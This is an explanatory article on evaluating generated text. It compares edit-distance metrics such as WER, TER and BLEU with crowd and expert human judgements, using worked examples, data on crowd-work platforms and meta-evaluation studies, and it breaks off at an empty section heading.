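# Crowd preference judgements and edit-distance metrics for evaluating generated text

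## Two ways to score a generated text

Developers of translation programs, summarisers, chatbots and programs that turn tables into prose need to know whether the text their programs produce is any good. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, treat all these programs as natural language generation, that is, software that takes an input (a sentence, document, question or table) and produces readable text from it. Each program is a system, and the text it produces for one input is an output. Evaluators often also have a reference, a text for the same input that usually comes from a person, such as a professional translation of a sentence.

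Few inputs have a single right output. Two good translators will word a sentence differently, and a long document has many fair summaries, so evaluators can't simply mark an output right or wrong. One way to score it is to count the edits that separate it from a reference text. The other is to ask people which of two outputs is better, or how good a single output is.

### One sentence, scored both ways

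Take the French notice *Le musée est fermé le lundi*, and suppose two systems translate it.

| | Text | Word edits | Edits ÷ reference words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The museum is closed on Mondays | | |
| System A | The museum is open on Mondays | 1 | 1/6 = 17% |
| System B | The museum does not open on Mondays | 3 | 3/6 = 50% |

An edit here means inserting, deleting or replacing one word, and the edit distance is the smallest number of edits needed to turn an output into the reference. System A's output needs one edit, to replace "open" with "closed". System B's needs three, to delete "does", replace "not" with "is" and replace "open" with "closed". Dividing the edit distance by the number of words in the reference gives the word error rate (WER), where lower is better. System A's WER is a third of System B's, even though visitors relying on System A's translation would arrive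 to find the doors locked.

A person can also judge the same outputs. She sees the French, or the reference if she doesn't read French. In a pairwise judgement, she clicks on the better of two translations. In a graded judgement, she sees one output at a time and moves a slider from 0 to 100. System B should win nearly every comparison, and on the slider it might get 95 to System A's 10. A pairwise judgement shows which output is better but not whether either is good, as Celikyilmaz and colleagues point out, while ratings on a scale can be inconsistent.

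This example was chosen so that one word carries the whole meaning. A garbled translation would also need many edits, and how closely the edit count tracks quality on real outputs has to be measured. Edit distance is a surface metric, an automatic score computed by matching characters or words. Nearly all the common metrics surveyed in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) are based on the same premise, that an output closer to the reference is better. Later methods include learned metrics, which are models trained on human judgements, and LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to score or compare outputs.

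### Who does the judging

Crowd workers are people who sign up on a website and do short paid tasks for whoever posts them. Much of the evidence on their judgement comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known such site for two decades. It opened in 2005 and, by Amazon's count, had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

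A customer, or "requester", posted tasks there and set the pay. Workers browsed a list that showed the requester's name, the task's title, the reward and the time left, according to the University of Waterloo's *Use of crowdsourcing services and other online panels*. Amazon charged requesters a fee of 20% of the reward, plus another 20% when ten or more people were to do the same task, according to its *Pricing* page. Requesters paid only for work they accepted, and many admitted only workers with a high approval rate, the share of past work that requesters had accepted. Workers worried a good deal about their approval rate. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) also reports workers saying that minimum response times, a common guard against careless work, often led them to do something else until the time had passed.

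Hara, Adams and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and found that pay was low, with median earnings of about $2 an hour and only 4% of workers earning more than $7.25. The average requester paid more than $11, but lower-paying requesters posted far more work. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker who joined Mechanical Turk in 2015 when illness kept her at home, describes single parents, carers and disabled people in the same position.

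Prolific, which started in 2014 and caters to researchers, recruits mainly through word of mouth and social media. According to Prolific, participants can answer background questions, such as their age and first language, researchers filter on the answers before a study opens, and the site notifies the people who qualify. Researchers must pay at least $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends $12. The company says it also verifies identities and runs more than 110 checks on response quality and misuse of language models.

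Those last checks matter because a judgement pasted in from a chatbot isn't a human judgement. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares responses to the same five-minute survey on both sites and flags 8% of the Prolific respondents for using a language model, against 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The samples were tiny (50 and 49 people) and the task was a survey, not a comparison of texts, but the gap is too wide to be a sampling accident.

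A well-run crowd study looks something like the one in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025). Its 428 Prolific participants earned $16 an hour, three of them judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the winner. (They compared user interfaces, not plain texts, but the procedure is the same.)

Experts such as professional translators, doctors and researchers in the field have knowledge that crowd workers usually lack, but they cost more. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used both. Three postgraduates in language processing earned $30 an hour plus bonuses, while Mechanical Turk workers earned more than the US minimum wage. The Mechanical Turk workers had to pass an English test, have a 90% approval rate over at least 500 tasks, and pass hidden check questions that made up 5–10% of each task.

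Volunteers can have relevant expertise. For *VISTA* (2025), linguistics undergraduates who answered a departmental email checked facts without pay or course credit, and they agreed closely with one another. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three of the researchers marked the outputs themselves because they thought the task was too complex for a crowd. However, volunteers are few, and people who mark their own project's outputs have a stake in the result.

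### What each method costs, and why both survive

Collecting three one-minute judgements on each of 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours of work, which costs $600 at Prolific's recommended rate. Prolific adds a 33.3% fee for academics (*What is your pricing?*), bringing the total to $800. If the developers then change the system, the evaluator has to pay for new judgements, and a new panel won't reproduce the old scores exactly.

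Computing edit counts for the same 1,000 outputs takes moments on a laptop, requires no recruitment, and gives the same result every time. Someone has to write the references, but only once. This is why edit counts and other automatic metrics caught on. Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that researchers fall back on such scores to track day-to-day progress and tune systems automatically, while still calling human evaluation the gold standard.

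Developers now use pairwise preference judgements to train language models as well as to test them, by rewarding the kinds of output that people chose. A systematic bias in the judgements can then affect the model's behaviour, whereas in testing it would only distort a ranking. Open-ended requests are another reason to use preference judgements, since a reference text is not much use when a question has many good answers.

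### Single outputs and whole systems

Meta-evaluation means testing a metric by how well it agrees with human judgements, and the result depends heavily on whether the comparison is at the segment level or the system level. At the segment level, evaluators compare scores for single outputs, typically a sentence or a paragraph each. At the system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test set and then compare the averages. Much of the data comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs open competitions. Two of its 2023 datasets had 12 to 15 systems and 557 to 1,976 segments, according to *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025).

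A metric that scores some sentences too low and others too high can still rank systems correctly, because these errors can cancel out when the scores are averaged.

The traditional measure of agreement is Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the metric's scores rise in a straight line with the human ones. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a single outlying system can create false confidence in a metric. Suppose people give four systems 82, 81, 80 and 20 points, and a metric gives them 50, 51, 52 and 10. The correlation is 0.998 because the metric separates the bad system from the rest, which people could easily do without it, but it ranks the three good systems in reverse order.

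Kocmi and colleagues answered with pairwise accuracy, in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021). It is the fraction of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) defines it:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in the same order) ÷ (all pairs)

Four systems make six pairs. In the example, the metric correctly orders the three pairs that include the bad system and gets the other three wrong, so it scores 50%, the score expected from guessing at random.

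Plain pairwise accuracy treats a tiny difference between two systems the same as a huge one. WMT's 2024 competition therefore used a softer version, which *TASER* (2025) explains. For each pair of systems, evaluators compute one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two systems were equal. The metric's credit is 1 minus the difference between the p-values. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.40, the credit is 0.62. For single segments, where people often give two outputs the same score, the competition's rules also credit a metric for predicting the tie.

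Even modern learned metrics can agree poorly with people on single segments. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that, on translations from WMT's 2025 round, three of them matched human preference on only 56–58% of segment pairs. Averaging scores by system did not solve the problem, as the best of the three reached a Kendall's τ of 0.29. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.29 means roughly 65% of system pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The level can also change which kind of metric looks best. The *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at system level in that year's metrics competition, while older reference-based metrics beat them on single segments.

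### Agreement, noise and bias

People who judge outputs (annotators) disagree with one another too. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators give the same answer, and it flatters them. If both call 90% of outputs "good" entirely at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

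A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Two annotators who agree on 85% of those outputs get a κ of only 0.17. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), people coded how published papers describe their annotators. The coders agreed on 79.2% of answers, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.585.

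Disagreement has two sources that need different remedies. Annotator noise is random variation, such as when a worker is tired or wavers between 60 and 70. Averaging reduces this error in proportion to the square root of the number of judgements. Annotator bias is a systematic tilt that averaging does not reduce. If an output deserves 70 points and workers' scores scatter by about 15 points around an average of 78, the mean of nine judgements will typically miss 78 by about 5 points. The mean of 900 will typically miss 78 by about half a point, but will still be about 8 points too high.

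*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers consistently rated the empathy in messages higher than experts did, with a median weighted kappa of just 0.33 between the two groups. The researchers suspect that untrained raters responded to how well-meaning a message seemed instead of to what it expressed. Hiring more such raters would have made the average score more precise without correcting this bias.

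Annotators who share a bias agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Low agreement sometimes comes from unclear instructions and sometimes from readers wanting different things from a text. That second kind isn't a fault, and it means that the idea of a single score the text deserves is a simplification.

### A yardstick with errors of its own

Researchers test metrics against human judgements, and when the two conflict they usually trust the humans. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave an automatic ranking of the systems in WMT's 2025 translation competition, but described the human ranking that would replace it as "more reliable". It warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking, which means generating several candidate translations and picking one by an automatic score.

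Human judgement is a sensible default, but it is often a rough measurement. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 recent papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Among the papers that gave numbers, the most common number of annotators was three and the median sample was 170 items. Fewer than half of the 284 papers reported any measure of agreement between annotators, and none calculated in advance how many judgements it would need to detect a difference.

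A sample of 170 is small for close contests. If those were 170 pairwise judgements and one system won 55% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 7.5 points, so the winner could still be the worse system. Reporting is also no better in the studies where care matters most. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers describe their annotators less fully when the task is evaluating models than when it is building datasets, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting where researchers used the human scores to validate LLM judges.

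When a metric matches human judgements on 80% of pairs, the other 20% includes both the metric's mistakes and the people's, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which are which.

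## What an edit distance counts and what it misses

Some of an edit count's mistakes follow from its definition, and anyone can find them by hand before collecting human judgements. An instruction from a medicine leaflet and two outputs can serve as an example.

| | Text | Word edits | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The patient should not take this drug before eating | | |
| Output A | The patient should take this drug before eating | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
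| Output B | Patients must eat before they take this drug | 7 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

Output A has by far the better score, even though a patient who followed it would take the drug on an empty stomach, contrary to the reference. With Output B, the patient would correctly eat first.

### How a program finds the smallest number of edits

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein defined the standard edit distance in 1965 while working on error-correcting codes. Each insertion, deletion or replacement of a symbol counts as 1, and the symbols can be letters, words or any other items in a sequence.

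There are too many possible series of edits to try them all, so programs build the answer up from shorter pieces. Write D(i, j) for the smallest number of edits that turns the first i symbols of the output into the first j symbols of the reference. The boundary conditions are:

D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

Turning i symbols into nothing takes i deletions, and turning nothing into j symbols takes j insertions. Every other value comes from three neighbouring ones. D(i, j) is the smallest of:

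- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes the output's i-th symbol
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts the reference's j-th symbol
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, which pairs the two symbols, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other

This is the full table for turning "form" (down the side) into "from" (along the top):

| | start | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
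| **f** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **r** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **m** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the cell in row "o" and column "r", the path from above takes 1 + 1 = 2 edits, the path from the left takes 1 + 1 = 2, and the diagonal path takes 0 + 1 = 1. The entry is the smallest of these, 1. The edit distance, in the bottom right corner, is 2 because Levenshtein's definition has no edit for a swap, although a typist who swapped two letters would count one mistake.

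Other versions weight the edits differently. Jurafsky's *Minimum Edit Distance* counts a replacement as 2, the same as a deletion plus an insertion. With those weights, Output B's distance rises from 7 to 11, while Output A's stays at 1. Two published edit distances are comparable only if they use the same weights and the same symbols.

### From a distance to a rate

Written out by type of edit, WER is:

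WER = (replaced words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the reference

Output B has four replaced words, one extra word and two missing ones. An edit distance can't be larger than the number of words in the longer text, since you can always replace words one by one and then add or delete the rest. WER can therefore exceed 1 only when the output is longer than the reference. Suppose the reference answer to a question is "No" and a chatbot's answer is "No, not before you have eaten". The chatbot's answer has five extra words for one reference word, so its WER is 5, or 500%. A blank output would score better, with a WER of 1. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) lists a variant called the match error rate, which adds the extra words to the denominator and so never exceeds 1. With this variant, the chatbot's answer scores 5/6, or about 0.83, which is better than the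 blank output's score of 1.

Counting characters instead of words gives the character error rate (CER), which penalizes near misses less. Writing "patients" for "patient" counts as a whole wrong word under WER but only one wrong character under CER. CER also suits Chinese, which has no spaces between words. However, writing "now" for "not" also counts as only one wrong character, even though it changes the meaning. Output B still scores worse than Output A under CER. Output A lacks 4 of the reference's 51 characters ("not" and a space), while Output B is 7 characters shorter than the reference and so needs at least 7 edits.

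On speech transcripts, counting errors by character can give different results from counting them by word. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026), 119 people compared pairs of transcripts of audiobook recordings, with the correct text in front of them but no sound. When they were unanimous, they chose the transcript with the lower character error rate (CER) 86% of the time and the one with the lower word error rate (WER) 75% of the time. They were unanimous on fewer than half of the 1,000 pairs, presumably the easier ones, so both figures probably overstate how well the metrics match people's preferences. Which speech recogniser was best also depended on the metric. The best by WER had a WER of 3.10% and a CER of 1.26%, while the best by CER had 3.28% and 0.97%, so the first got fewer words wrong but more letters wrong in each of those words.

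### Moving a block of words

Translators often put phrases in a different order, and WER counts edits for every word that ends up out of place. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) therefore added a fourth edit, which moves a block of neighbouring words. Each move counts as one edit, regardless of the block's length or how far it moves. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. The translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits divided by the average length of the references.

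Finding the true minimum is NP-complete once blocks can move, so no known method is fast on every long input. Snover and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the permitted move that most reduces the ordinary edit distance until no move helps. It then adds the number of moves to the distance that remains. To keep the search short, it considers a move only if the block exactly matches the reference words at its destination and both the block and those words are currently mismatched. A greedy search can miss the best combination of moves, so the reported TER is sometimes higher than the true minimum.

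For Output B, the program can move "before" to the position after "drug". Five ordinary edits remain, making six in all, so its TER is 6/9 = 0.67. That is only slightly better than its WER of 0.78. In an example from Snover and colleagues, the reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week" and the output begins "This week the Saudis denied". Moving "this week" costs 1 and turning "the Saudis" into "Saudi Arabia" costs 2. The output also lacks the word "American" later on, which brings the total to four edits for 13 words, or 31%. Only the missing "American" takes anything away from the meaning. (Snover and colleagues also proposed HTER, which compares an output with a corrected version of itself.)

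### BLEU and its relatives

Other surface metrics count shared pieces of text instead of edits. BLEU measures what share of an output's runs of one to four words also occur in the references, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE, a common choice for summaries, mainly measures what share of the reference's runs of words occur in the output. chrF combines both measurements but uses runs of characters. Higher is better for all three. BLEU also scores the dangerous medicine instruction higher. Output A gets 0.61, while Output B gets 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

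BLEU doesn't directly limit the order of matching pieces, and *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) works out how much disorder this permits. A break falls wherever two neighbouring words in the output don't occur side by side in any reference. No matching run of words crosses a break, so the pieces between breaks can go in any order without lowering the score. An output of k words with b matching pairs has k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! ways.

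Callison-Burch and colleagues give the example of a clumsy translation about a man boarding a plane to Miami. It has 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 pairs of adjacent words that match a reference translation. Keeping those pairs together leaves 8 blocks, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders with a similar BLEU score. One of these orders begins "which will he was, when taken". For some sentences from a system in a 2005 evaluation, the number of orders was above 10⁷³. Words that don't match a reference can also be replaced with other words that don't match, such as "black" and "helicopters" for "when" and "taken". Better translations have fewer possible orders because more of their adjacent words match, which leaves fewer blocks to rearrange.

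WER penalizes changes in word order, but it also gives the same score to very different texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 450,000 ways to replace one word of the nine-word medicine instruction, and every one has a WER of 0.11. These include changing "drug" to "medicine", which is harmless, and changing "not" to "now", which reverses the instruction.

### Why the dangerous output wins

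The "medicine" and "now" outputs get the same score because every edit counts equally, however much it changes the meaning. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a recogniser that transcribes "Patrick" as either "Patricia" or "playing". Both errors give the same WER, although "Patricia" is at least a name.

Ellis and colleagues found cases in medical conversations where this matters. In one mock consultation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breath whether her throat was closing up, and the recogniser turned her reply, "Not throat", into "not so". Clinicians rated the error's impact as significant because the transcript lost her denial of a dangerous symptom. In another consultation, the doctor asked about nausea, and "been feeling fine actually" became "it's sitting fine actually", which the clinicians considered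 harmless. The dangerous transcript had the lower WER, 0.12 compared with 0.33 for the harmless one.

Each transcript contains two word edits, so the difference in WER comes entirely from the length of the replies, 17 words against 6. The dangerous error got the better score because it was in the longer reply. Ellis and colleagues calculated 28 automatic metrics, including learned ones, and all of them ranked the two transcripts in the wrong order. They chose the pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

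Output B has a different problem, which is that the reference is only one of many good texts. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) built a tool for compactly recording all the correct translations of a sentence, and found that ordinary sentences have billions. For example, if a sentence has ten places where a translator can choose among eight wordings, and the choices don't affect each other, it has 8¹⁰ versions, or just over a billion. A test set usually contains one of these translations, or perhaps four.

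An edit count counts differences between two correct versions as errors. One shortest list of edits for Output B replaces "Patients" with "The", "must" with "patient", "eat" with "should" and "before" with "not". It then deletes "they" and adds "before eating" at the end. None of these edits corrects a mistake. "Eat" and "should" are unrelated, and the program pairs them only because of their positions. The edits reflect differences in wording and word order, so a developer could not use the list to find out what was wrong with the system.

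The reference can also be worse than the output. Only an exact copy of the reference has an edit distance of 0, so an output that improves on the reference scores worse than a copy of it. If the writer of the medicine reference had left out the word "not", Output A would have a perfect score and the correct sentence would have one error.

This used to be a minor worry in translation, but no longer is. In WMT's competitions, experts mark errors in a sample of translations, treating the human reference as the output of one more system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the results for 2022 to 2024. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in the first two years, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the language pair and year, 19% to 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, though many of these errors were minor issues of style or fluency.

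Kim and colleagues then took English–German sentences with two human translations, treated one as the output and the other as the reference, and kept the 288 segments in which experts had found no errors in the output. The average chrF score was 59.9 when the reference was also error-free and 52.2 when it wasn't. Some of that gap must come from harder sentences, because a metric that doesn't use the reference also gave lower scores where the reference was flawed. chrF's correlation with human scores was 0.14 with error-free references and −0.16 with flawed ones, but only 73 segments had error-free references, too few to distinguish 0.14 from zero.

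A translation can also be better than the reference in one respect and worse in another. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations are now more accurate than the human reference but still clearly less fluent. An edit count penalises a translation for correcting a factual error in the reference in the same way as it does for a clumsy phrase.

### What the usual repairs leave unsolved

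The simplest fix is to collect several references and compare each output with the nearest one, as TER does. Suppose an evaluator adds "Patients must eat before taking this drug" as a second reference. Output B is now two edits from a reference instead of seven, but Output A is still one edit from the original reference, so it still scores better. Adding references can never increase an output's distance from the nearest one, so Output A will never be more than one edit away.

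A tool like Dreyer and Marcu's accepts many more wordings. If it covers every correct one, Output B matches one exactly and finally scores better than Output A. However, people have to prepare the wordings for each new sentence, and every edit still counts the same. "Patients must eats before they takes this drug" contains two grammatical errors that would confuse nobody, yet it needs two edits, one more than the instruction that reverses the meaning.

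Another repair is to give edits different weights. The Embedding Error Rate, one of the metrics compared in *HATS* (2026), counts a replacement as a smaller error if the two words have similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program derives from the contexts in which a word occurs. Replacing "Patrick" with "Patricia" should count less than replacing it with "playing". But opposites such as "open" and "closed" also occur in similar contexts, so confusing them may count as a small error too. The weights apply only to replacements, so they don't change how a missing "not" is counted.

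Ellis and colleagues included a version of WER that gives important words more weight. It gave the dangerous "not so" transcript an error rate of 0.009 and the harmless one 0.111. The harmless transcript's error rate was therefore about twelve times the dangerous one's, compared with about three times under plain WER.

Snover, Madnani and colleagues (2008), in *TERp system description*, adjusted the edit penalties in TER-Plus, an extension of TER, to agree better with people's scores. That helps on average, but a penalty that suits missing words in general will be too low for a missing "not", which matters more than most.

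Some recent methods for speech transcripts count only the errors that matter. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, propose an error rate based on errors that affect the meaning. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) measures the share of utterances whose transcripts lose the intended meaning, so wrong filler words don't affect the score, but a single wrong name can make the whole utterance count as an error. Both address the right problem, but they rely on a language model to judge which errors matter, so the score is only as reliable as that model's judgement.

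The last common repair is to stop counting synonyms and different forms of a word as edits. TER-Plus does this with lists of synonyms and paraphrases, and with stemming, which cuts words down to a common root so that "eat" matches "eating". Suppose a program accepts "patients" for "patient", "eat" for "eating" and "must" for "should", and can also move blocks. Output B still needs four edits: two moves, one replacement and one insertion. A list of synonyms can't show that "should not take it before eating" and "must eat before taking it" are the same instruction, because the equivalence depends on the whole sentence. Accepting synonyms can also leave mistakes uncounted. "Narcotic" is a synonym of "drug" in some sentences, but on this leaflet it would alarm people.

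### Where an edit count is sound

Edit distance still works well when careful people would all write nearly the same reference. A transcriber has to write down the speaker's exact words, and a spelling corrector usually has one word to recover. Callison-Burch and colleagues make the same point by contrasting speech recognition, where WER is the usual metric, with translation, where good versions differ in their words and word order.

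Even a transcript has a few acceptable versions, and evaluators usually remove the differences before counting errors. Ellis and colleagues wrote numbers out as words, put everything in lower case, and removed punctuation and fillers such as "um". Removing the fillers alone left 20 of their 298 faulty transcripts with no errors. Without this step, a recogniser that wrote down every "um" could score better or worse than one that left them out, depending on whether the person who typed the reference included them.

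The "not so" transcript shows that having a single correct answer isn't enough to measure how much harm errors do. For that purpose, an error count is safest for comparing systems that make similar kinds of mistakes. If about one error in fifty is dangerous for both recognisers, the one with half the WER will also make about half as many dangerous errors. But if one tends to lose short words like "not" while the other mostly gets fillers wrong, their error rates are little help in judging which is safer.

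An evaluator can check whether a task suits an edit count by asking two competent people to write references independently and calculating the WER between them. For a clear recording, the WER should be close to zero. For the medicine leaflet, it could easily be 78%, since a good translator might write either the original reference or Output B. If the WER between two good references is larger than the gap between the systems' scores, a lower edit count may only mean that a system happened to use the same words as the reference.

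## How well surface metrics agree with human judgement

The medicine leaflet example shows that an edit count can rank two outputs in the wrong order, but finding out how often this happens with real systems takes meta-evaluation on their outputs. Few meta-evaluation studies include a plain edit distance. Some include TER, and nearly all include BLEU or another metric that counts shared runs of words or characters, so much of the evidence about edit counts comes from similar metrics.

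### Weather forecasts and restaurant descriptions

Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, tested BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics on programs that describe changes in the wind for weather forecasts. From two studies, they concluded that the metrics might be a useful guide to the quality of the language, though the evidence was weaker than they would have liked. They also concluded that the metrics were not a useful guide to the quality of the content. This is unsurprising because the metrics compare wording, and a forecast of 25 knots differs by only one word from a reference that has 15.

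Reiter and Belz also worried more broadly that a reference shows what a writer wrote, while most human evaluations measure a text's effect on readers, and writers don't always produce what serves readers best. One study they review evaluated programs that describe an object so that a person can pick it out from others. No automatic metric correlated significantly with how quickly or accurately people found the object, although the metrics tended to correlate with one another. In a later evaluation of such programs, people's ratings of the content correlated strongly with accuracy.

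According to Reiter and Belz, most of the early evidence for BLEU in translation came from judges who knew only one language and compared each output with a single reference, without any context. This weakens the evidence because the judges were doing roughly what BLEU does by counting, so some of the agreement came from the way they judged. BLEU's inventors also found that it agreed better with monolingual judges than with bilingual ones.

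Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested 21 metrics, including TER, on systems that turn a list of facts (such as a restaurant's name, area and price range) into a sentence. They collected 2,460 outputs from three systems on three datasets, one about hotels and two about restaurants. Crowd workers saw the facts with two systems' sentences side by side, and rated each sentence on a six-point scale for informativeness, naturalness and quality, defined as grammar and fluency. Three workers rated each sentence, and no worker could rate more than 20.

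The table gives the highest correlation that any word-matching metric reached for each system and dataset. These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw scores. A lower TER is better, so the table reverses its sign. METEOR, LEPOR and SIM also compare an output's words with the reference's.

| System and dataset | Informativeness | Naturalness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
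| TGen, Cambridge restaurants | 0.30 (BLEU-1) | 0.19 (TER) | 0.16 (TER) |
| LOLS, Cambridge restaurants | 0.20 (ROUGE) | 0.19 (TER) | 0.16 (METEOR) |
| RNNLG, San Francisco hotels | 0.09 (BLEU-1) | 0.10 (METEOR) | 0.10 (METEOR) |
| LOLS, San Francisco hotels | 0.14 (LEPOR) | 0.20 (TER) | 0.12 (TER) |
| RNNLG, San Francisco restaurants | 0.13 (SIM) | 0.17 (ROUGE) | 0.09 (METEOR) |
| LOLS, San Francisco restaurants | 0.28 (LEPOR) | 0.19 (METEOR) | 0.18 (LEPOR) |

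These figures are low, and even so they overstate how well the metrics agree with human judgement, because each is the best of about a dozen, chosen after the results were known. Novikova and colleagues also tried a random number as a metric, and its best correlation was 0.09. TER ranked first in 5 of the 18 cells, tied with METEOR for the most, so counting edits worked no worse than the other metrics. Most of the word-matching metrics were statistically indistinguishable from one another.

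Noise in the crowd's ratings lowers every correlation, but it doesn't fully explain why the correlations are so low. The workers agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even if 0.45 were the reliability of the three workers' combined scores, a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.67 (the square root of 0.45), more than twice the best result in the table.

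The metrics did little better at predicting the crowd's choice between two sentences written from the same facts. They were right 31–50% of the time, compared with 25–45% for random scores. (Random scores fall below half because ties count as a third possible answer.) On the Cambridge restaurants, TER and the other word-matching metrics beat chance on all three criteria. On the hotels, TER beat chance only for informativeness. On the San Francisco restaurants, it did so only after the researchers rounded its scores to the crowd's six-point scale, which turned tiny differences into ties.

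Two outputs from the study show how this happens. For a hotel with internet access, the reference is "the donatello has internet" and LOLS produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". This sentence scored 6 with the crowd and 1.4 on the word-overlap metrics. For another input, LOLS produced "i but i but i but" and so on for 19 words, which scored 1 with the crowd and 1.1 on the metrics. Plain WER ranks the gibberish above the good sentence. The good sentence needs ten edits to match a four-word reference, for a WER of 250%, while the gibberish needs 18 edits to match a 13-word reference, or about 138%.

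Average scores for whole systems looked more promising, and Novikova and colleagues concluded that the metrics were reliable at that level. Each of the three datasets had two systems. The system with more word overlap had higher average informativeness on all three datasets, but higher naturalness on only two and higher quality on one. Several of these differences were tiny, and three pairs of systems can't establish reliability. On the Cambridge restaurant data, LOLS, whose training rewarded BLEU and ROUGE, had more overlap than TGen but lower average ratings for naturalness and quality.

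In this study, the word-matching metrics agreed better with human judgements of informativeness than of fluency, the opposite of what Reiter and Belz found. The most likely reason is the kind of mistake the systems made. A system that leaves out the price range drops several of the reference's words, which any word-matching metric will detect, whereas a wrong wind speed in a weather forecast changes only one word.

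### Bad outputs make a metric look good

Novikova and colleagues sorted the outputs by human score and found that the metrics agreed with the human scores much better on bad outputs. Correlations with word-matching metrics were between 0.3 and 0.5 for sentences the crowd rated uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good sentences. Since the crowd rated 79% of the sentences as good for informativeness and at most 7% as bad on any criterion, the overall correlations were bound to be low.

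The same metric would therefore have scored better on a worse set of systems. Mathur and colleagues describe the system-level version of this problem in their warning about outliers. The *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* cites this risk as a reason WMT relies on rankings.

Learned metrics have this weakness too. *In the Blind* scored about 80,000 candidate translations with three of them, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.87. The researchers attributed this to the metrics distinguishing usable translations from broken ones, because agreement with people was much lower among good translations. On the 1,409 translations that people had rated best in an earlier dataset, the correlation with human scores was 0.495 for MetricX-24, 0.166 for xCOMET-XL and 0.071 for CometKiwi-XL.

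This makes old validation studies hard to reuse. Current systems seldom produce text like "i but i but i", at least in widely spoken languages, so most comparisons today are between the kinds of output the metrics judged worst. A correlation measured in 2009 or 2017 can't be applied to these comparisons.

### How much room there is for rewording

Surface metrics have agreed better with human judgement where good outputs resemble each other. Speech recognition is the clearest case, as Sharma and colleagues' comparison of transcripts suggested. Reiter and Belz make a similar point about surface realisers, programs that only have to put already chosen content into grammatical sentences. Because the content, and sometimes the vocabulary, is fixed in advance, fewer good outputs differ from the reference.

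Word-overlap metrics often disagree with human judgements of literary translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a systematic review of literary translation by language models, in which seven studies reported both word-overlap metrics and the judgements of experts or readers. The two broadly agreed in only one of those studies. The more inventive a translation is, the less likely it is to use the same words as a reference.

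For ordinary translation, agreement between surface metrics and human judgement falls somewhere between the levels for transcripts and novels. By the early 2020s, the evidence seemed to favour metrics trained on human scores for this kind of text, but WMT's 2025 results made this less clear.

### Surface metrics' good year

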